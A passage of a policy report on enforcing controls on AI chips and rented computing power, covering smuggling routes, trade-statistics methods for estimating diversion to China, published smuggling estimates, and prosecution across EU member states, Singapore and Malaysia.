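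Training one large model across five countries is difficult because the chips normally exchange results constantly and long-distance connections are slow. Researchers have developed methods that let chips do this less often. But the customer may not need to connect the sites at all. It can run separate experiments in each country, or use some sites to generate training data and others to serve its users.

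Splitting rentals among hosts hides a customer's total use just as well if the threshold counts operations. A customer that rented 1,000 chips from each of 17 hosts for six months would pass 10²⁶ operations, while each host would see about 6% of the total.

Someone has to add up what each customer rents across all hosts. Every host could report customers above a modest size, grouped by ultimate parent, to a single EU-wide body. Tax offices already hold a crude version of this information in VAT reports, which also cover services sold to businesses in other member states. The reports don't distinguish computing power from other services, and a customer with no EU establishment would not appear in them. Still, a small Viennese company paying large sums to hosts in four other countries would stand out to anyone who checked the reports.

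### The ban on services to Russia

The EU has already shown that it can control services throughout the single market. In October 2022 it banned companies from supplying IT consultancy to the Russian government or companies based in Russia. It extended the ban to certain business-management and industrial-design software in December 2023, and to AI services and high-performance computing in October 2025. These bans apply directly in every member state, so a Russian company that a Frankfurt host turns away cannot lawfully rent the same chips in Warsaw. They depend on who receives the service, so they apply wherever the servers are and whether or not anything crosses a border.

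However, the bans depend on where the customer is based. A Russian company's subsidiary in Vienna is an Austrian company, so the bans generally don't cover it unless it passes the service on to Russia. The American headquarters test does cover such subsidiaries, so a European control on rented chips would work better if it used the same test.

The precedent works only for controls that the members want. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments, which have to renew the economic measures against Russia every six months. They could conceivably agree on similar limits for Chinese military users, but not on a ban that stops hosts in Frankfurt from serving customers in Austria, which would contradict the single market's guarantee of free movement of services.

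### Privacy, cost and competitiveness

Customers may reasonably object that their use of computing power is a trade secret. A rival that learned that a drug company had rented 5,000 chips in March could infer a lot about its plans. European customers may also dislike sending such records to an American agency, and the EU's data protection law restricts handing personal data, such as a director's passport details, to foreign authorities. Most of these problems are manageable if the host keeps the identity documents, an auditor inspects them on site, and the host shares only the parent company's name and the total amount it rents. A European body could hold the totals and release them in response to a specific request. The check described above doesn't require hosts to read customers' code or data, which would be much harder to defend.

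The cost objection is strongest for small hosts. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, reported in August that controls on remote use could increase compliance requirements for cloud providers and data centre operators in Southeast Asia. Official estimates are little help in judging this burden. BIS expected its H200 rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year and only 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which plainly leaves out the work of vetting remote users. But large rentals can bear the cost. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, a customer just above the American threshold pays about €1.1 million a month, so even a €10,000 check would be under 1% of the first month's bill. Light checks for small customers would keep the cost off university groups and start-ups.

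The competitiveness objection was sound against the 2024 proposal, which would have bound only American cloud companies and their resellers. A customer that disliked the questions could have moved to a French provider. The November rule depends on the chips used, so it binds a French host with Nvidia hardware as much as an American one. Chinese customers may still leave for providers that use Chinese chips. Washington can accept that more easily than Frankfurt, where hosts would lose income for the sake of an American policy on which they had no vote.

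Large American cloud companies also employ compliance teams, while a German host with 2,000 chips may have one lawyer. Uneven enforcement would make this worse, because hosts in a member state with relaxed supervision could take business from hosts that vet customers carefully. A single EU standard for large rentals would help honest hosts even if it were no stricter than what BIS already expects of them.

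## Detecting and measuring diversion

Ping checks and inspections can show that particular chips have gone missing. Governments also need a rough estimate of how many chips get past every check, so they can decide how much to spend on enforcement and whether a cap on one country is worth having. Smugglers don't report their sales, so economists mostly estimate smuggling from trade statistics, using two main methods.

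A mirror comparison compares the exports one country reports with the imports its trading partner reports. The two customs services should be counting the same goods, so if a gap opens soon after a new control, traders may be misleading one of them. An expected-trade comparison compares a country's actual imports with an estimate of what it would have imported without the control. If a country next to a restricted one suddenly buys far more servers, and similar countries elsewhere do not, some of the servers are probably going to the restricted country.

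### An invented example

Suppose Washington leaves country A free and caps its neighbour B, and the two still have customs posts on their shared border. The figures are imaginary, in millions of dollars:

| | Year before the cap | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers that A imports | 200 | 500 |
| AI servers that similar countries import | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Ordinary computers that A imports | 100 | 120 |
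| Ordinary computers that similar countries import | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI servers sent from A to B, according to A | 20 | 20 |
| AI servers sent from A to B, according to B | 21 | 130 |

The last two rows give the mirror comparison. Before the cap, B's figure was 5% higher than A's, which is normal because import values usually include freight and insurance and export values do not. After the cap, A's $20 million should appear in B's records as about $21 million. B recorded $130 million, so $109 million of servers reached B without appearing as servers in A's export records. A's exporters had a reason to hide them, since Washington might see those records, but B's importers did not, because B's law does not forbid the servers.

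The first four rows give the expected-trade comparison. A's server imports grew from $200 million to $500 million. Similar countries bought 50% more servers that year, so A's imports would probably have reached $300 million anyway. A also bought 20% more ordinary computers while similar countries bought no more than before, which suggests that its economy was doing unusually well. Allowing for both, A's expected imports are 200 × 1.5 × 1.2 = $360 million, which leaves $140 million unexplained. Economists call this triple differencing because it compares years, countries and types of goods.

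At $250,000 a server, the two estimates come to about 436 and 560 servers. They are close enough to make diversion likely, but they don't prove it, because A may have opened a large data centre that year, which would inflate the second figure.

### The same methods inside the EU

If A is Germany and B is Austria, customs officers don't collect the data in the last two rows. Since 1993, the EU's statistical offices have relied on a survey called Intrastat, in which firms report each month what they send to and receive from other member states. Only firms above a yearly threshold have to report. Member states set their own thresholds, and in 2025 Germany raised its to €1 million for goods sent and €3 million for goods received.

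The Frankfurt distributor's order of 250 servers, worth about €62.5 million, is far above the reporting threshold. If the distributor sold the servers openly to Vienna and filed an honest return, the statistics would include them, under a product code that also covers ordinary servers. A firm that sent only three such servers a year would not have to report them, but a smuggler would need 84 of these firms to move all 250, so the threshold is not the main weakness.

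The bigger problem is that a mirror comparison can reveal only contradictions between two records. If a Viennese buyer takes delivery in Frankfurt as though it were a German customer, then drives the servers home without telling anyone, neither country records the movement and their figures still agree. Since 2022 the statistical offices have also exchanged firm-level data on exports between members, and a member may use its partners' figures to compile its own imports. When a member does this, the two figures being compared come partly from the same data.

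Open borders weaken the expected-trade comparison less, because chips from outside the EU still pass customs when they enter. But Germany buys so many servers that the €62.5 million Frankfurt order would be hard to notice. If Germany imported €10 billion of servers a year, and economists could predict that total to within 5%, their margin of error would be €500 million, or eight times the order. The method would work better for Malta, where an unexpected order of that size would stand out.

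The country of entry can also mislead. Many goods for German buyers clear customs at Rotterdam, and some are counted as Dutch imports. So an increase in Dutch server imports might mean that Dutch or German firms are buying more, or that somebody is moving chips on to a capped member.

### The Eurasian Economic Union

The closest real test of these methods comes from the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union of Russia, Belarus, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments imposed broad sanctions on Russia and further sanctions on Belarus, but kept trading with the other three members. Goods that reach Kazakhstan can continue to Russia with minimal checks, much as they can go from Germany to Austria.

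Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, used triple differencing to look for this trade. Because Russia had stopped publishing its trade statistics, they used monthly export data from the EU and Britain, covering about 5,400 product categories from January 2017 to December 2022. They compared exports to Russia, and to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, with exports to the rest of the world. They also compared exports before and after the sanctions, and sanctioned with unsanctioned goods.

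The model controls for each country's total demand in each month, worldwide swings in trade in each product, and each country's usual demand for that product. This accounts for some innocent explanations. For example, if Armenia's economy had simply been booming, Armenians would have bought more unsanctioned goods too.

EU and British exports to Russia more than halved, and the fall was about 80% steeper for sanctioned goods than for others. Exports to the three neighbours rose by between 50% and 252%, and sanctioned goods rose by 30% more than other goods. Before March 2022, trends for the two kinds of goods had not diverged. New supply routes appeared within two to four months.

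*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), by the same three economists, adds data for 2023 and a mirror comparison, which checks the exports one side records against the imports the other side records. Lorries from the EU often cross Russia to reach Kazakhstan, so an exporter can declare Kazakhstan as the destination and the goods can stay in Russia. From 2017 to 2021, the three countries recorded about as many imports from the EU and Britain as those exporters recorded sending them. The ratio of imports to exports fell by more than 40 percentage points in 2022 and fell again in 2023. More than $2 billion of goods went missing each year, about half of the abnormal exports to the three countries.

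Chupilkin and colleagues' most useful result for the EU concerns countries that border the customs union but do not belong to it. The ratio of recorded imports to exports fell by only about 6% in those countries, an order of magnitude less than in the three members. They think this is plausibly because officers at the union's outer border record whether goods have left. The neighbours also differ from the members in other ways, but the contrast is still the best available measure of how much a customs post matters.

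The mirror comparison worked in this case because the goods crossed the customs union's outer border and the EU recorded them on the way out. It would not have detected a trader who properly imported servers into Kazakhstan and then drove them to Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues warn that records of trade inside the union are probably incomplete. The Frankfurt order resembles the Kazakhstan example. Taiwan or the United States records sending the chips to Germany, Germany records receiving them, and the diversion happens afterwards. Of the two methods, only the expected-trade comparison has much chance of detecting it.

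### Rival explanations for the trade growth

Some of the growth may have been legitimate trade. Many companies in Central Asia used to buy Western goods from distributors in Moscow. When those distributors lost their supplies, the companies had to order directly from Europe. Orders from Kazakhstan then count as new European exports to the country, even if nothing goes on to Russia. Triple differencing cannot fully remove this effect, because the Moscow distributors lost mainly sanctioned goods, and direct orders would have risen most for those same goods.

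The product categories are also broader than the sanctions, because a category counts as sanctioned even if the ban covers only part of it, such as champagne but not prosecco. Some of the trade took place under older contracts that the sanctions allowed companies to complete.

Neither explanation accounts for goods that never arrived, since a direct order from a Kazakh shop would appear in Kazakhstan's import records. The three countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia grew to more than three times what the trend in other goods would predict, which also suggests resale. Some of that resale may have been lawful where it happened, as the Frankfurt distributor's sale to Vienna would be under EU law. *Under the Radar* (2023), a research paper on Russia's neighbours, describes both legal and informal routes.

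Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, used the International Monetary Fund's totals to judge that the exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus were far too large for local demand. They conceded that this evidence was circumstantial. The product-level studies provide stronger evidence because they compare goods that Russia could no longer buy directly with goods that it still could.

The extra exports to the three countries amounted to only about 10% of the lost direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom* reported that the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, similarly found that rerouting only partly offset the loss for most Western countries. China and Turkey filled much more of the gap with their own exports.

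Despite that average, rerouting replaced a large share of the lost trade for hundreds of individual products. AI chips are more like those products because they are small and valuable, and a Chinese buyer cannot easily get an equal substitute from another supplier.

The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, and missing trade in those goods then fell somewhat relative to other goods. Rerouting was weaker for products whose buyers usually depend on bank finance, which supports using banks as an extra check. But The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* relays a report that exports of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025.

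### AI chips in trade records

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual AI chips instead of unusual trade totals. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would buy about 54 servers, or 430 chips, at $250,000 a server.

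C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, under contracts signed between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The buyers often included the chips in large orders covering many products, and the sellers were often regional firms with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. One state-owned institute bought four A100s, an Nvidia model that the United States has restricted since 2022, for what it called a communications management platform.

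C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and its contract records cover about six months. Kondi concludes that the findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume. That is surely right, because only smugglers who are careless or unafraid of customs officers would write "Nvidia H100" on a customs form.

Malaysian authorities intercepted a more careful attempt in October 2026. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that the senders had falsely declared the servers as electric components. A search of trade data for AI chips would have missed this shipment, which was worth almost as much as all 50 in the C4ADS study combined.

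A mirror comparison can sometimes reveal false labels if the sender lies and the buyer does not. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The importers had less reason to lie than the exporters. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of eight-chip AI servers at $250,000 each, it would represent about 100,000 chips.

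Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, because importers usually record the country where goods were made, while exporters record the next known destination. A Malaysian-made server that reached China through Hong Kong could therefore appear in Chinese records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysian records as an export to Hong Kong. The gap is good evidence that something unusual happened on this route, but weaker evidence of its scale.

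The expected-trade comparison is harder to use for AI servers because demand is growing so fast nearly everywhere. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, and buyers had a reason to order early because companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule that May. Some of the servers may also have gone on to China. The export total doesn't show how much each factor contributed, and Malaysia's 2022 imports are a poor guide to what it would have bought in 2025 without smuggling.

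### Megaspeed

The largest single discrepancy involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. It had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, by November 2025, according to press investigations cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia staff later visited its sites and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000, or 37% of the total, would have cost about $1.7 billion.

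Tom's Hardware reported that US officials had also noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres. Kondi traced the company's complicated ownership to ultimate owners who may have ties to China. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

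None of this proves that the 50,000 chips went to China. They might have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

Comparing the number of chips a company bought with the number found in its buildings is useful inside a customs union because it does not depend on border checks. BIS could make this comparison for a Frankfurt hosting company, using the manufacturer's sales records and an inspection.

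### Estimating the total

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved to China, so researchers estimate the number with models that combine known cases with guesses about the unknown ones. Some models count physical chips, while others convert them into "H100-equivalents" because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains the conversion, which divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

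*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made the first widely used estimate of chip smuggling. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including one order of servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

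WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. Sellers can exaggerate, so these catalogue claims do not prove that any chips were delivered.

The core of the CNAS model multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. It assumes between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. Multiplying the two lowest values gives under 8,000, and multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million. The model is reasonable, but most of its precision comes from how it combines those ranges.

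Epoch AI added an estimate from the other end of the supply chain, based on indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The largest entry is the Super Micro case. Epoch then adjusted the total down, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, and up, to account for undetected smuggling.

Estimates of total smuggling depend most on the assumed detection rate. If chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s did reach China in the known cases, an 80% detection rate implies a true total of about 190,000. A 25% rate, Epoch's middle assumption, implies 600,000, and a 10% rate implies 1.5 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch based its middle assumption partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

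Epoch's estimate based on diverted chips has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and its estimate based on sellers in China has a median of 700,000. Combining them gives 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch gives a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. These figures cover only hardware physically moved to China, not computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

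Epoch's comparison of the three public estimates gives these medians and 90% ranges:

| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

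The three estimates are not independent, so their similarity is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch used the CNAS model for its estimate of sellers in China, and both groups relied on many of the same newspaper investigations. If those investigations led them to overestimate how much a typical seller handles, all three totals would be too high. Epoch's combined range is narrower than the range of either of its two estimates because Epoch averaged them, but averaging reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ.

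A commonly repeated figure is that smugglers moved over 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. It appears in the interview by Tavenner, who credits it only to "one estimate". The source is more likely Epoch's 466,000, which counts physical chips over the same two years, than ChinaTalk's 452,000, which is closer but counts H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's figure for physical chips is 378,000. Both estimates are the middle of a range whose top is several times its bottom, so anyone quoting the figure should give the range as well.

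### Whether chips have moved through the EU's internal market

No public case shows smugglers moving restricted AI chips from one EU member to another to evade an American control. Epoch's list of alleged diversions names no European companies. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes transit points in Southeast Asia.

On 8 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that Chinese smugglers had recently begun buying chips in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark after Washington tightened controls in Southeast Asia. The Italian site Byoblu's *Contrabbando di chip Nvidia verso la Cina, il Financial Times* (2026) and the German financial news report *Nvidia-Chips für China* (2026) both repeated the claim. It is plausible, because American rules leave those countries largely unrestricted and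 the November rule made five alternative routes harder. But it concerns chips leaving Europe for China and does not show that anyone moved them between EU members first, though a smuggler who bought servers in Denmark could easily fly them out of Frankfurt.

The lack of detected cases inside the EU is weak evidence of whether an American cap on chip exports to Austria would work. Washington has never enforced such a cap, so nobody has had a reason to smuggle chips from Frankfurt to Vienna. Even if a cap came into force, a lack of detected cases would still mean little, because the available methods would probably miss most smuggling.

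Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that Austrian buyers are evading the cap, and that investigators would miss any evasion nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, the official should lower the estimate only to about 47%. If the search had a 90% chance of finding evasion, finding nothing would lower it to about 9%. Inspecting large data centres in Vienna and comparing the chips there with licences would come much closer to a 90% chance of detection than studying trade statistics would.

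Trade statistics are more promising for detecting chips that leave the EU for China, because both sides still record that trade at customs. Economists could repeat the Malaysian comparison with China's recorded server imports from Germany, France and Denmark. A large gap would support the Financial Times report, and BIS could then ask which European buyers received the missing servers.

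## Prosecuting breaches when several governments share one market

Suppose investigators trace the Frankfurt order by luck. One of the 250 servers breaks down, the data centre in Vienna asks the American manufacturer for a repair, and the manufacturer matches the serial number to one it sold to the Frankfurt distributor. Austria's cap was full, and nobody applied for a licence. The manufacturer refuses the repair and reports the match to BIS.

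### From a repair request to a case

BIS can reconstruct the first sale from within the United States by subpoenaing the manufacturer's order file, the distributor's signed promises and the emails about delivery. The distributor's invoices are harder to get. The EAR require foreign companies to keep records of such deals for five years and show them to BIS on request, but BIS agents cannot search an office in Germany. Avellar and Grunewald think tracking chips through a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

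If the distributor refuses to hand over its records, the United States can ask Germany for help under a legal assistance treaty. German prosecutors would then apply for a search warrant, but German law generally allows a search on another country's behalf only if the conduct would also be an offence in Germany, and selling servers to Vienna is not. German customs officers can audit the distributor's books for compliance with EU export rules and might see the Viennese invoice, but they would have no reason to act on it.

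The European authorities can do much more if the Viennese buyer has shipped the servers on to China and the EU's dual-use list covers them:

| Authority | Main legal basis | If the servers stay in Vienna | If the buyer ships them to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | EAR | Can fine both firms and cut off their supplies | The same |
| US Justice Department | Export Control Reform Act | Can indict anyone who broke the rules wilfully | The same, with a better chance of extradition |
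| German prosecutors and customs investigators | Foreign Trade and Payments Act, section 18 | No offence | Can search the distributor and charge its managers if they knowingly took part |
| Austrian prosecutors and customs | Foreign Trade Act | No offence | Can lead the case, search the data centre and seize any servers still there |

Austria's Foreign Trade Act will become the Security Export Act, with simpler procedures for exporters, according to *New export controls* (2026), an analysis by the law firm CMS.

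### What Washington can do to a foreign firm

The United States has jurisdiction over a reseller in Frankfurt on the principle that "the law follows the goods", which Avellar and Grunewald quote from US government guidance. BIS can impose civil penalties without going to a criminal court, and generally without proving that the firm knew it was breaking the rules. The maximum for each violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The Frankfurt order is worth about €62.5 million, so the distributor could face a penalty of about €125 million.

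How well a €125 million penalty deters a firm depends on the firm's assets. If the distributor earned an extra €6 million from the Viennese sale, the penalty would outweigh the gain as long as the chance of paying it was above about 5%. But a firm with assets of €10 million can't lose more than that, so the chance would have to be above 60%. A shell company with no assets can ignore the fine altogether.

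German courts don't enforce another state's fines, so BIS also depends on the firm's willingness to pay. Large European companies are usually willing, because they need American suppliers and customers. In 2021 the German software company SAP paid more than $8 million to settle American cases over exports to Iran, which it had reported itself.

Losing its supplies is worse for a chip distributor than a fine. BIS can issue a denial order, which forbids anyone to supply the named firm with goods covered by the EAR or to help it get them. BIS can issue a temporary order without hearing the firm first, but it must show that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. A temporary order can last up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, stopped its main operations within weeks of receiving a longer denial order in April 2018. BIS lifted the order that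 July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

BIS can also put the distributor on its Entity List and then usually refuse licences to supply it. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe that a firm's activities threaten American security or foreign policy, but does not have to prove a violation. In March 2022 BIS listed 91 organisations in ten countries, including Estonia, Latvia, Malta, Slovakia and Spain, for supporting Russia's military and security services. The list works well against an established company with a reputation, but the owner of a small reseller can register a new firm in a few days.

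People who wilfully break the rules face up to 20 years in an American prison, if prosecutors can get them to the United States. Germany's constitution forbids extraditing German citizens to countries outside the EU, and Austria protects its citizens in much the same way. Extradition treaties also generally cover only conduct that both countries punish. So if the distributor's managers sold servers to Vienna and did nothing else, an indictment would mainly stop them from travelling to the United States.

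People suspected of supplying Russia or China face a greater risk of extradition outside their home country, even elsewhere in the EU. In August 2024 Cyprus extradited Arthur Petrov, a Russian-German citizen whom American prosecutors accused of sending microelectronics to Russia. His German citizenship would have protected him if he had stayed in Germany. Extradition can still fail for practical reasons. Artem Uss, a Russian businessman facing similar charges, escaped from house arrest near Milan in March 2023, a day after an Italian court approved his extradition.

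### The cost to relations with allies

The United States has used these powers against European firms before, with poor results. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The British and French governments ordered their companies to honour their contracts. The Commerce Department then issued denial orders against firms in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany, and the dispute grew until Reagan dropped the ban that November.

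The threat of a listing can also do economic damage. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips, belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS had put on the Entity List. Dutch court papers showed that in June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid the same restrictions. That September the government took special powers over the company, citing poor governance, so American pressure may not have been decisive. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia chips, and European carmakers soon ran short.

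European governments would probably tolerate the United States blacklisting a German distributor that had smuggled servers to China, since Germany could prosecute the same conduct. But a distributor that sold servers to a buyer in Vienna would have broken no German or EU law. The German government could hardly let the United States shut that company down without protest, and it might respond more slowly to the next US request for help with a case involving China.

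### National prosecutors and the 2024 directive

Member states are also responsible for punishing breaches of EU export rules. The Dual-Use Regulation requires each member to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, and leaves the details to national law. Article 25 also created an Enforcement Coordination Mechanism, through which licensing and enforcement agencies exchange information on unauthorised exports, audits and prosecutions. The mechanism can't open a case, search a warehouse or order a member to prosecute.

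Member states have gone further on sanctions, where Directive 2024/1226 requires them to criminalise breaches and circumvention of EU measures. The maximum prison sentence for serious offences must be at least five years, and the maximum fine for companies must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. According to National Law Review's *Lost in Transposition* (2025), serious negligence is enough for an offence if the goods are military or dual-use.

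The directive would help less with AI chips than this suggests, because it covers sanctions and not export licensing in general. Under it, sending a server from Vienna to Moscow is a crime, but shipping one to Shenzhen without a license generally is not, because the EU has no broad trade sanctions against China. The penalty for the Shenzhen shipment therefore depends on each member state's law.

EU members had until 20 May 2025 to write the sanctions criminalisation directive into national law. *Infringement Proceedings for Not Transposing Sanctions Directive* (Wahl, 2025) reported that the Commission opened procedures against 18 of them that July. By 18 June 2026 it had closed six of these, according to a count by the London lawyer O'Kane (2026) in *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive*, which names only five of the six states. Italy, Czechia, Hungary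 and Malta had also passed laws, but their cases were still open. Another eight states had never faced a procedure, not counting Denmark, which the directive does not bind. If those eight are included, about 18 of the 26 bound states had written the directive into law.

Germany is among the states that have adopted the necessary law. Its parliament did so on 15 January 2026 by revising the foreign trade act that also covers unlicensed exports, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany Tightens Sanctions Enforcement*. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that many breaches that used to be administrative offences are now crimes if the exporter acted intentionally.

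Austria, the destination in the running example, is among the slowest. In its *June infringements package* (2026), the European Commission gave Austria, Spain and France two months to comply or risk a court case. Austria's governing parties had failed to agree on a draft law the year before. According to News.at's *EU-Sanktionen-Richtlinie verspätet auf Schiene gebracht* (2026), Austria could owe a lump sum of €4.5 million plus €8,800 for each day since the deadline, nearly €10 million in total if the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 as planned. It would be the first such penalty Austria has had to pay the EU.

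APA-OTS's *Justizausschuss* (2026) reported that parliament's justice committee approved the bill on 2 December and that the full chamber had yet to vote. Harald Stefan of the far-right FPÖ, which opposed the bill, complained that it would punish even slight negligence. He expected at least twice as many cases and thought the courts lacked the staff to handle them. The justice minister, Anna Sporrer, expected few cases and planned for little extra staff.

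Despite the delay, Austrian law already sets prison terms of six months to five years for exports that break a sanctions ban and for other breaches worth more than €100,000, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*.

### Many investigations, few sentences

Prosecutors have opened many Russia sanctions cases but finished few. B4Ukraine cites a law firm's count of more than 2,000 sanctions investigations in the EU, Britain and Switzerland by April 2024, nearly 750 of them in Finland. Journalists found only eight prison sentences for Russia-related sanctions crimes since 2022. Germany had opened more than 1,400 investigations by July 2024, including 406 in Hesse, which includes Frankfurt. Prosecutors in Mainz had closed 50 of their 79 cases without action, and those in Stuttgart had closed most of theirs.

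B4Ukraine accepts that a shortage of investigators explains some of this, but thinks three features of the law matter more. One is that the lists of controlled goods are incomplete. In August 2022 an Italian company sent machine-tool parts to a Russian military supplier under six customs codes, only one of which was then on the EU's lists. The parts under the other five codes could be exported freely, although they probably belonged to the same machines.

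The EU's standard of knowledge is also high. The catch-all clause for unlisted goods covers an exporter's mere suspicion only where a member state has extended it, and B4Ukraine found none that had. Until December 2024, exporters also had no duty to check their customers, so a company could avoid knowledge by not looking, which leaves investigators very little evidence in its files of what it knew.

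Some prosecutions have succeeded anyway. In July 2024 a higher court in Stuttgart sentenced a businessman to six years and nine months for sending Russia electronic components, including parts for military drones. The same month it sentenced another man to seven years for supplying machine tools to makers of sniper rifles. French police had arrested him under a European arrest warrant, so being in another EU country did not protect him from prosecution. In 2023 a Rotterdam court sentenced a trader to 18 months in prison for sending microchips and other electronics to Russia.

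These cases support B4Ukraine on one point. Both Stuttgart defendants had hidden the real buyers, and that deception helped to prove they knew what they were doing, whereas a manager who never asks leaves no such evidence. But the court still imposed a long sentence for the machine-tool sales, which dated from 2015, when the lists were much shorter and exporters had no duty to check customers. Germany's federal prosecutors, who have more specialists than a local office, brought both cases. That suggests the number and skill of investigators matter more than B4Ukraine allows.

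The closed cases also vary, and closing one does not necessarily mean letting a smuggler go. Stuttgart prosecutors described a typical case as an employee who sells goods to Russia illegally but gains nothing from it, and thought a fine on the company might suit such cases better than a criminal trial. Dividing eight sentences by 2,000 investigations does not give a conviction rate, because many investigations were recent and some concerned frozen assets, not exports.

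The law has also changed since B4Ukraine collected its figures. The directive's negligence standard for dual-use goods partly addresses the complaint about knowledge, at least for sanctions. It would not help prosecute unlicensed exports of AI chips to China, which would still depend on national export law.

### Singapore's fraud case and Malaysia's permits

Singapore does not treat a breach of another country's export rules as a crime in itself, so its prosecutors have used fraud law. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that executives of the Aperia group allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers. The servers went on to Malaysia. The police, who acted on an anonymous tip-off, said the servers most likely contained items under American export controls. They also blocked the sale of a house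 worth about S$55 million.

Prosecutors charged four companies in July 2026. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reported in November that a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, faced 41 charges. Those charges concern 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026), nearly four times as many as in the Frankfurt order. The charges remain allegations, 21 months after the first people arrested appeared in court.

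An offence based on false statements suits Singapore because much of its role in the trade is paperwork. Tan notes that 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter went to Singapore, while products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Singapore's fraud offence also does not require proof that the supplier lost money.

German and Austrian fraud law generally requires a financial loss. If a Viennese buyer lied to a Frankfurt distributor about where it would install servers but paid the full price, prosecutors would struggle to show a loss. Germany could close this gap by making it a crime to give a supplier a false end-use statement for listed goods. The law would apply wherever the goods went, so it would not restrict trade with Austria.

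In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through its territory. Traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment. In a letter released that October, Senator Cotton credited Malaysian officials with cracking down on diversion and asked the Commerce Department to help them screen the owners of new data centres (Senator Cotton's office, 2025).

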